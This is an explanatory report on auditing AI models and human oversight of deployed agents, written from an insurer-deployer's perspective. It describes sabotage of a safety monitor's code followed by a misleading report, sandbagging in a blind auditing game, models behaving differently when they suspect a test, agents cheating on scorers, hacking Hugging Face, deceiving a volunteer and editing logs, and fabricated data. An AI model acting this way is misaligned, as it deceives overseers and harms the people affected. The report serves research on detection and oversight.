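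The descriptions can be false, so auditors look for repeated themes and try to confirm them in other ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A user could see that the answer was in the wrong language, but the researchers needed both the model's internals and its training data to find the cause.

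| Access | Result in the audits | Where a deployer usually stands |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Sheshadri and colleagues: 35.5% success with chat alone; Lamerton and Roger: none without knowing the politician | Has them |
| Many transcripts | Treutlein and colleagues: all three overt saboteurs, with a human reader | Has its own logs, but seldom stages tests |
| Reasoning text | AISI: mismatches with the output in most cases of continued sabotage | Sometimes has it, in full or in summary |
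| Internals | Anthropic: 12–15% success, against under 3% | Lacks them, unless the weights are public |
| Training data | Anthropic: three of three teams with data succeeded, and the one without failed | Lacks it |

Access to a model's internals doesn't always help. In AuditBench, the tools that used internals did worse than the best tools that only prompted the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the hidden-objective model and found the opposite pattern. Simple output-based techniques revealed almost nothing, while one internal feature was active whenever the model exploited a flaw. But they ran no blind audit, so it isn't clear that investigators would have noticed or understood the feature.

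A deployer that runs a model with public weights has more ways to audit it than most deployers do. It could examine the model's internals or try the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which retrains a small part of the model. In controlled tests, the method exposed hidden behaviours even though the testers didn't know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods, and few insurers employ anyone who could use it.

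Deployers also have real working material that auditors need to make their tests realistic. An audit that invents its situations can look artificial, and a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would at work. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code from systems in use. Petri's score on a measure of how closely its transcripts resembled real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Some newer audits, including the one in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), start from recordings of real work. An insurer could supply such material from its own claims system after removing customers' details.

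### What an operator would have seen

An operator who reviewed one task at a time could have caught some of these models' bad work without learning what was wrong with the models. For example, an operator who cooks would remove chocolate from an omelette recipe, but would have no reason to connect it with an odd film recommendation in another user's conversation, though both could come from the same objective.

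Operators could have caught the saboteurs' blatant acts if they had looked in the right place. For example, an operator who read the changes to the safety monitor's code, and knew what the code was for, could have seen that it no longer detected anything. In its closing message, the model said only that the service was working again.

Such acts would also have been rare. When Treutlein and colleagues tested the two subtler saboteurs on coding tasks from Anthropic's customers, fewer than 1% of responses contained egregious sabotage. If the true rate were one task in 200, an operator who reviewed 20 tasks a day would see a case about every ten working days, and could reasonably take it for a bad mistake. Ordinary models misbehave too. In *Gram* (2026), an automated audit by Google DeepMind, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs that gave them an incentive for sabotage, in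 many cases because they were too eager to reach a goal or play a role.

Fifty such operators would together see about five acts of sabotage a day, which would make the pattern much easier to spot, but only if someone collected the cases. A deployer could borrow Bowman's method by having software score its logs and asking an experienced person to read the worst 30 transcripts each week. Bowman audits models for a living, and untrained people did no better than chance at recognising deceptive messages in Shi and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of reader probably matters. The reader would also need the full transcripts, because the summaries left out the evidence.

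This wouldn't help against a behaviour as narrow as the one Lamerton and Roger planted. Their models acted normally in at least 97% of the test conversations that lacked either the politician or the kind of user needed to trigger it. A claims handler could review such a model's letters for years without seeing the planted behaviour.

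## Blind tests for models that underperform on purpose

The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' audit revealed themselves in a few transcripts that a person could read. A sandbagging model may leave no such evidence. *Propensities Please* (2026) also points out that testers have to measure sandbagging against the model's true capability, which they may not know. In December 2025, AISI, the non-profit research group FAR.AI and Anthropic published a blind test of whether specialists could still detect sandbagging.

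### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues split into a red team and a team of auditors. The red team, which had three or four people, prepared five models and chose the tests, which covered reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, security challenges and noughts and crosses. Two of the models sandbagged, Cedar on many of the tests and Oak only on the security challenges. Each performed much better when its input contained a hidden trigger, which proved that it still had the ability. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. On the tests that counted, they scored no more than five percentage points below the models they came from. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to see whether the auditors would mistake these for signs of sandbagging.

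The auditors, another three or four specialists, had far more access than a deployer usually does. They had the models' weights, the transcripts of every test, and a weaker model known to be honest. They weren't allowed to compare the five models with one another, because real evaluators often have a single new model to judge. To win, they had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%.

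In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and permission to train, and they classified two correctly.

| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
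| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. They recommended deploying only Cedar, the sandbagging model they had missed. Flagging nothing would have classified three of the five models correctly. The auditors' stated probabilities are probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confidence, but four of their five verdicts were still wrong.

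Even the one correct verdict was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging on the security challenges and not on the reasoning puzzles, but the auditors were more confident that it was sandbagging on the puzzles (92%) than on the security challenges (75%).

### Why honest models looked guilty

Yew was a copy of the honest model the auditors used for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors thought Yew was almost certainly sandbagging. They expected a model of that size to do better, so they became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed.

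An AI agent that read transcripts for the auditors made a similar mistake with Baobab, which got 49.9% of the science questions right. The agent suggested that the model might have aimed for about 50% to look neither weak nor strong, and it treated garbled arithmetic as deliberate nonsense. An investigator who expects sandbagging can see almost any score or mistake as confirmation.

The auditors reached most of their first-phase verdicts by changing the instructions before a test and looking for surprising rises in the score. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Honest models sometimes improved as much as sandbagging ones, even after irrelevant prompts, although the auditors had expected sandbagging models to improve much more. Different models also responded to different prompts, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

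The most accurate evidence in this phase came from probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also gave false alarms on other models, and the auditors couldn't tell what the probes were responding to, so they largely disregarded the readings. That caution was reasonable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes varied from model to model and were poor at detecting new types of deception.

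The auditors had done better in an earlier practice game, with 40 person-hours and five simpler models that the red team had made little effort to disguise. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and cleared all three benign ones. The main game therefore shows how badly a capable team can do when someone has prepared the models to mislead it, not that auditors always do worse than chance.

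### Restoring the ability without proving deceit

In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models, or continue their training on a small set of examples. For each test they tried, they took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly, trained the audited model on it repeatedly, and ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors raised their estimate of the chance that it was underperforming on purpose from 25% to 96%. Maple's scores didn't rise in the same way, so the auditors lowered their estimate for Maple just far enough to clear it.

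The auditors ran out of time before they could do this training on the security challenges. They had trained Oak only on other kinds of problem, which hadn't changed its security score, so they switched their verdict on Oak from correct to wrong. A later check found that training on one correct demonstration of a security challenge would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The auditors also never trained Yew. With more time, they might have classified four of the five models correctly, though Taylor and colleagues already knew the answers when they did this analysis.

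A single demonstration from the right test restored full performance in both sandbagging models every time. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the honest comparison model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same replies and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

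The size of a rise in score isn't enough to tell whether a model was sandbagging either. Oak's score rose by about 35 points, although the hidden trigger improved it by only 13. At least some of the rise must have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging, such as learning how to approach the task.

Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 security problems, then solves 30 after one demonstration. The developer now knows the model can solve 30 and can restrict its access accordingly, whether the model had been holding back or the testers had elicited its ability badly. But the cause of the low score matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised, because a model that hid its ability in one test might do so in another. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training as the remedy for now and ask for better ways to detect sandbagging.

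A score that stays low after training is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the training may have failed to bring it out. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some test models resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning the same models on good examples quickly restored their performance. Developers use reinforcement learning to estimate dangerous abilities before release, so the type of training behind a reassuring result matters.

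Good demonstrations are easy to supply for a security challenge with a known solution. Open-ended work such as research may have no answer that everyone accepts as correct, and Taylor and colleagues think such demonstrations may be impossible to produce for it.

### One game, one team

Catching one of two sandbagging models is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true catch rate anywhere from 1% to 99%, so Taylor and colleagues give no general rates. Both models were also based on Llama 3.3 70B. Only one team examined them, under time pressure, and every test had clear right answers.

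The biggest difference from a real case is that the red team directly trained the models to underperform. A model that developed the habit on its own might have to work out when to fail, and its reasoning text could then reveal what it was doing. It might also represent its deception more clearly inside the network, which would make it easier for probes to detect. But it might resist training that these test models did not resist. The game's results therefore don't show whether real cases would be easier or harder to find.

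Other test models have been easier to catch. Jang and colleagues detected theirs with monitors that read the models' reasoning, with monitors that saw only their actions, and by adding random noise to their weights. Noise can raise a model's score by disrupting whatever makes it underperform. When Taylor and colleagues tried noise after their game, the best scores were on average about 9% above normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above where it wasn't, but the results varied too much to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

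Researchers have also borrowed a method that psychologists use on people who may be faking memory loss. On 100 questions with two options each, a person who remembers nothing should get about 50 right. Guessing produces a score of 35 or lower only about 0.2% of the time, so someone who scores that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this method to small language models instructed to underperform, but did not find the expected avoidance of right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), describes a different sign, in which one model chose option E or F for 58% of its answers. The follow-up warns that such a sign might not work on a more sophisticated model.

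How often commercial models sandbag of their own accord is another open question. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. If spontaneous sandbagging is rare, nearly all the accusations from a method that flags most honest models will be false.

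### When the model suspects a test

A model can only sandbag selectively if it can tell a test from real work. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has become common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

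Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internals and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Neither Anthropic's figure nor the higher one is a rate of misbehaviour or sandbagging, because a model may consider that it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway.

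There is some evidence that models behave differently when they don't suspect a test, which matters to anyone deploying them. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* summarises a study in which researchers edited models' reasoning. Removing signs that the model recognised a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the same thing happened in an ordinary safety test, the published rate could be little more than half the rate in real work.

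The bias can also run the other way. During a security test that AISI ran in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real, since a model can make the same mistake when the people are real.

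Even a large test is weaker if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 1,500 tasks. That would normally rule out deliberate underperformance at rates above about 1 in 500. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the tasks, it showed no suspicion in only 60, and 60 clean results rule out only rates above about 1 in 20. Those 60 may also be unusual tasks, and so not a fair sample of the deployer's work.

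The model may also have had suspicions it didn't state in some of the 60. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models AISI had tested, the limit was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning can presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

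Evaluators have started to withhold judgement for this reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. More realistic tests help somewhat. In AISI's simulation of an AI company's internal coding work, models were much less likely to consider that they were being tested than in Petri's standard scenarios. But such tests take time to build, and some outside testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get far less time with models before release. Taylor and colleagues' auditors missed Oak because they ran out of time.

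A deployer that inherits these results should read ability scores and behaviour scores differently. Unless the model cheated, its ability score is a minimum, because it might be able to do more than it showed. A behaviour score may be too high or too low, and the deployer usually can't tell which.

### What a deployer can do

Fine-tuning is the only option below with good experimental support, and that support comes from test models.

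| Option | What it could reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on correct examples | Ability that the model wasn't using, for whatever reason | Restored performance in several kinds of test model |
| Compare with other models | A score that is oddly low | Mixed; comparison with an honest model misled Taylor and colleagues' auditors |
| Keep records of past performance | A change after an update, or a gap between tests and work | No direct test against sandbagging |
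| Ask the developer for elicitation results | Whether reported scores are close to the model's best | No test of whether asking helps |

A deployer can fine-tune a model only if it has the weights or the developer offers a fine-tuning service. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that, with access to the weights, ordinary fine-tuning on examples already brings out hidden ability. The insurer has plenty of good examples in the letters its claims handlers wrote. It would have to use examples of the same kind of work, because training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the one it was sandbagging. If the model's letters improved afterwards, the insurer would have a better drafting tool, but the improvement would not show that the model had been sandbagging before.

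Comparing models takes less work. If four similar models draft a correct letter for about 90% of old claims and the insurer's model manages 65%, someone should find out why. But such comparisons can easily mislead. In the auditing game, the small comparison model did so well at noughts and crosses (97%) that honest larger models looked suspicious beside it. The rules also barred auditors from comparing the five models with each other or working out which original model each came from, so the game didn't test the comparisons a deployer would most naturally make. A low score is a reason to try fine-tuning or better prompts before drawing any conclusion about intent.

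Records of a model's past accuracy can show whether it got worse after an update. If the insurer tests the model on the same 200 old claims with known outcomes after every update, a drop from 90% correct to 80% is very unlikely to be chance. But the drop could have many causes other than deliberate underperformance, and a model that has underperformed since its first day will show no drop.

The insurer could also run the same past claims through its normal system, without marking them as a test, and compare the results with those of an announced test. A model that did clearly better on what looked like ordinary work would deserve a closer look. The idea is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried it as a way to detect sandbagging.

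The remaining option is to ask the developer, the only party that usually has training access, access to the model's internals and enough time. Some developers already examine the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether its models have strong covert capabilities and discusses sandbagging spread thinly over many tasks. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

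A deployer could ask whether the developer fine-tuned the model on correct demonstrations from the tests relevant to the deployer's work, and how much the scores rose. It could also ask how often the model suspected it was being tested, and how much its behaviour changed when the researchers suppressed that suspicion. The last of these answers would be the most useful for predicting how the model will behave at the insurer, but according to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of that change.

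## What is known from oversight of systems in use

A deployer's records contain only the errors that someone found, so they can't show what share of errors operators catch. If an insurer's complaints file holds 40 wrong letters from last year, its claims handlers may have let through 40 or 4,000.

The way people search for errors also affects which ones they find. In July 2026, OpenAI described a search for misbehaviour in past ChatGPT conversations that starts with those in which the user's tone became negative. This search should be good at finding answers that annoyed people, but it will tend to miss the best-hidden errors, because someone who believes a persuasive wrong answer has no reason to be annoyed.

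Records from real use do show how people oversee AI when their own work depends on it, which few experiments can.

### Invented cases in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with names and reference numbers. These errors should be among the easiest for an operator to catch. Anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists. Lawyers learn to do this as students, and they have a professional duty not to mislead the court.

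Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public list of court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had invented, usually citations. The list tripled in less than ten months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 cases in late December 2025, most of them from that year. On 10 October 2026 the list contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

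More lawyers probably use AI now, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, so the increase doesn't mean that lawyers became three times as careless. The list also includes people who represented themselves. Nobody knows how many filings contain citations from an AI, or how many invented ones lawyers removed before filing. If lawyers caught 99 of every 100 invented cases, the list could include only the one they missed, and only if the court noticed it.

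But lawyers signed some of these filings, and they could have looked up the cited cases and understood the results. Presumably they didn't look up any of the citations, or didn't look up all of them. More legal training is unlikely to help with this, because they already knew how to find a case.

Courts have responded by explicitly requiring lawyers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state is changing its rules so that filings must include a signed statement verifying that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can still sign the statement without looking up the cases.

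AI tools that search real legal databases before they answer also make things up. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33%. An answer can also cite a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point, and someone has to read the decision to check for that. Charlotin's list consists mostly of fake citations, perhaps because those are the easiest for a court to prove.

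Courts also have an advantage over most deployers because the other side pays someone to look for mistakes. A customer who receives the insurer's refusal letter usually has no lawyer to look up the clause.

### Approving an agent's actions

Users of coding agents make far more decisions than lawyers do, and developers can count them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This high rate could reflect good judgement, since most commands are harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

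In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

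The danger was visible in the command, so the testers mainly had to read it. People who approve a visibly dangerous command are unlikely to catch a dangerous one that looks ordinary. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, which it was about to turn on by default.

Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for the testers, so the fall in their detection rate during a session may reflect lower sensitivity or a higher threshold for objecting. If the testers rejected safe commands about as often as ordinary users reject requests (3%), their overall sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8. That is better than chance, so a very high threshold would explain many of the misses. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different people.

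Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off those requests for certain commands.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they approve its actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, draws on millions of interactions. It reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

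Experienced users may have replaced step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, describes the increase in interventions as small. Not every interruption means the user caught an error, since people also stop an agent to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. These figures show that experienced users inspect fewer individual actions, but not whether they miss more errors.

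Anthropic has one comparison from real work, limited to sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose which kind of oversight to use, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

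### Right numbers from the wrong method

Reviewers who do look closely face a different problem, because a correct result can come from a faulty procedure. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists tested coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The scientists ran each agent, then examined its results and logs. They knew the methods thoroughly and were looking for failures, so they were among the best-prepared reviewers in this evidence.

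In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It used data from only one fly, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The team found the mistake only when it reviewed the agent's procedure.

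Someone who checked only the final numbers could not have caught this error. The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another set of flies. The insurer would have a similar problem if its model rightly refused a claim but cited the wrong clause, because the next customer whose letter cites that clause might have a valid claim.

Passi and Singh call this kind of review after-the-fact auditing. It requires a usable record and someone with time to read it. In one system they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while answering a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour. Asking an agent to explain what it did is quicker, but the explanation may be incomplete or false.

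Passi and Singh also describe real-time monitoring, in which people look for problems early enough to intervene. In their example, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, Ryo, checked a simple graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines on the graph don't alternate, something has already gone wrong.

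This check takes seconds, but it misses some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the legs still alternate on the graph. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know that this kind of mistake happens and compare the same frame in both files.

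The scientists didn't watch the agents continuously, so the example shows what a useful monitoring display might contain but doesn't measure how well people monitor a running agent. Live monitoring would be harder because the reviewer would have to interpret the graph before the agent moved on.

Users steer the agent before it starts, by setting its limits and telling it how to do the job. The team disagreed about how much to specify. With a short prompt, the agent chose its own method and did slightly worse. A long prompt with intermediate steps and helper code cost more to run, and the team risked doing the scientific thinking for the agent. That risk matters mainly when the goal is to test the agent fairly. Ordinary users would be glad to supply the method, but they can only warn the agent about mistakes they foresee, and they save little time by delegating if they must spell out every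 detail.

Passi and Singh studied a few cases in depth and reported no rates. But in all their examples, reviewers had to know how to do the work properly to catch the errors. A person who knew only that AI makes mistakes would have had no reason to object to the proxy fly or to expect a shift of one frame.

### Who noticed when agents misled people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects cases of agents acting against their users' or developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that about 25 of 44 such incidents involved deception, and five involved actions that could fool users even on closer review. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the incidents came from developers' public reports, private reports from companies and METR's own tests. The counts therefore don't estimate how often agents deceive people, and they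 leave out any agent that fooled everyone.

Automatic scoring is also easy to game. METR found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that would take a person at least eight hours. Anthropic reported another case, in which an agent cheated on a problem and then widened a confidence interval to make its solution look plausible. The agent's reasoning mentioned human review, but a reader who saw only the finished analysis would probably have taken the wide interval for ordinary caution.

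Developers can miss such behaviour even when they hold the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The activity leading to the attack began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, and learned only afterwards that its own agents were responsible.

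The agents' written reasoning later helped explain what had happened. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the agents wrote about altering transcripts to trick an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and use of tools much more closely.

In a security test that AISI ran the same month, Mythos 5 created false identities and pressed a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had no monitoring designed for the test, but its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The volunteer rejected the code.

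That rejection was a success for human review, and the reviewer didn't work for AISI or the developer. But it is a single case, and nobody knows how many reviewers would have approved the code. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

In another incident, OpenAI agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

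OpenAI has since started to publish its own incident reports. In one of the first six, a model searched for companies' earnings figures, failed to find them and made them up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. In another, a model wrote itself instructions during training to hide mistakes and invent missing data. All six cases involved unreleased models or training runs.

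People discovered most of these incidents through evidence other than the agent's finished work, such as network traffic, edit histories and written reasoning. An insurer can keep some of that evidence too. But a claims handler who reads one letter at a time won't see it unless someone collects the logs, stores them where the agent can't change them and has time to read them.

### Skill after routine use

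Reviewers who rely on an AI may also lose the ability to do the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the source of Sánchez's example, reports on four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it. Their detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

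The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. Their detection rate was the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth. The first figure covers 795 patients examined in the three months before the software was introduced, and the second covers the 648 examined without it in the three months after. The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

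The doctors may have come to rely on the software to find growths for them, but their workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme at about the same time, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors had begun to hurry. The detection rate also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, which can happen by chance.

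Results from the examinations that used the software are also hard to interpret. Doctors found growths in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software typically raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had lost a good deal of skill, or the later patients had fewer growths to find.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

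| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. But the trial could have missed a real decline, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase.

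Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. People might pay less attention while they expect help and recover once they know they won't get any. A hospital could correct a temporary drop in attention much more easily than a lasting loss of skill. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years of use. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, though the doctors may also have improved with practice in that time.

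Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make a broader claim about AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about plant operators from the skill of doing the work to the skill of judging it. When an agent does the work, people get less practice at looking for evidence and comparing explanations, and they need that practice to recognise a bad result.

Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this argument with studies of sustained AI use and with programmers' accounts of losing touch with the code they have to review. But they did not measure how often operators caught errors before and after months of work with an agent. The colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors could find growths without AI, which is related to noticing that an AI is wrong but is a different skill. Anthropic's testers became worse at rejecting dangerous commands within a single session,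 so habit or fatigue is a more likely explanation than lost skill.

A deployer that already plants known errors could test the argument on its own staff. The insurer could randomly choose half of its claims handlers to write letters without the model one day a week, then compare the two groups' catch rates and false alarm rates after six months.
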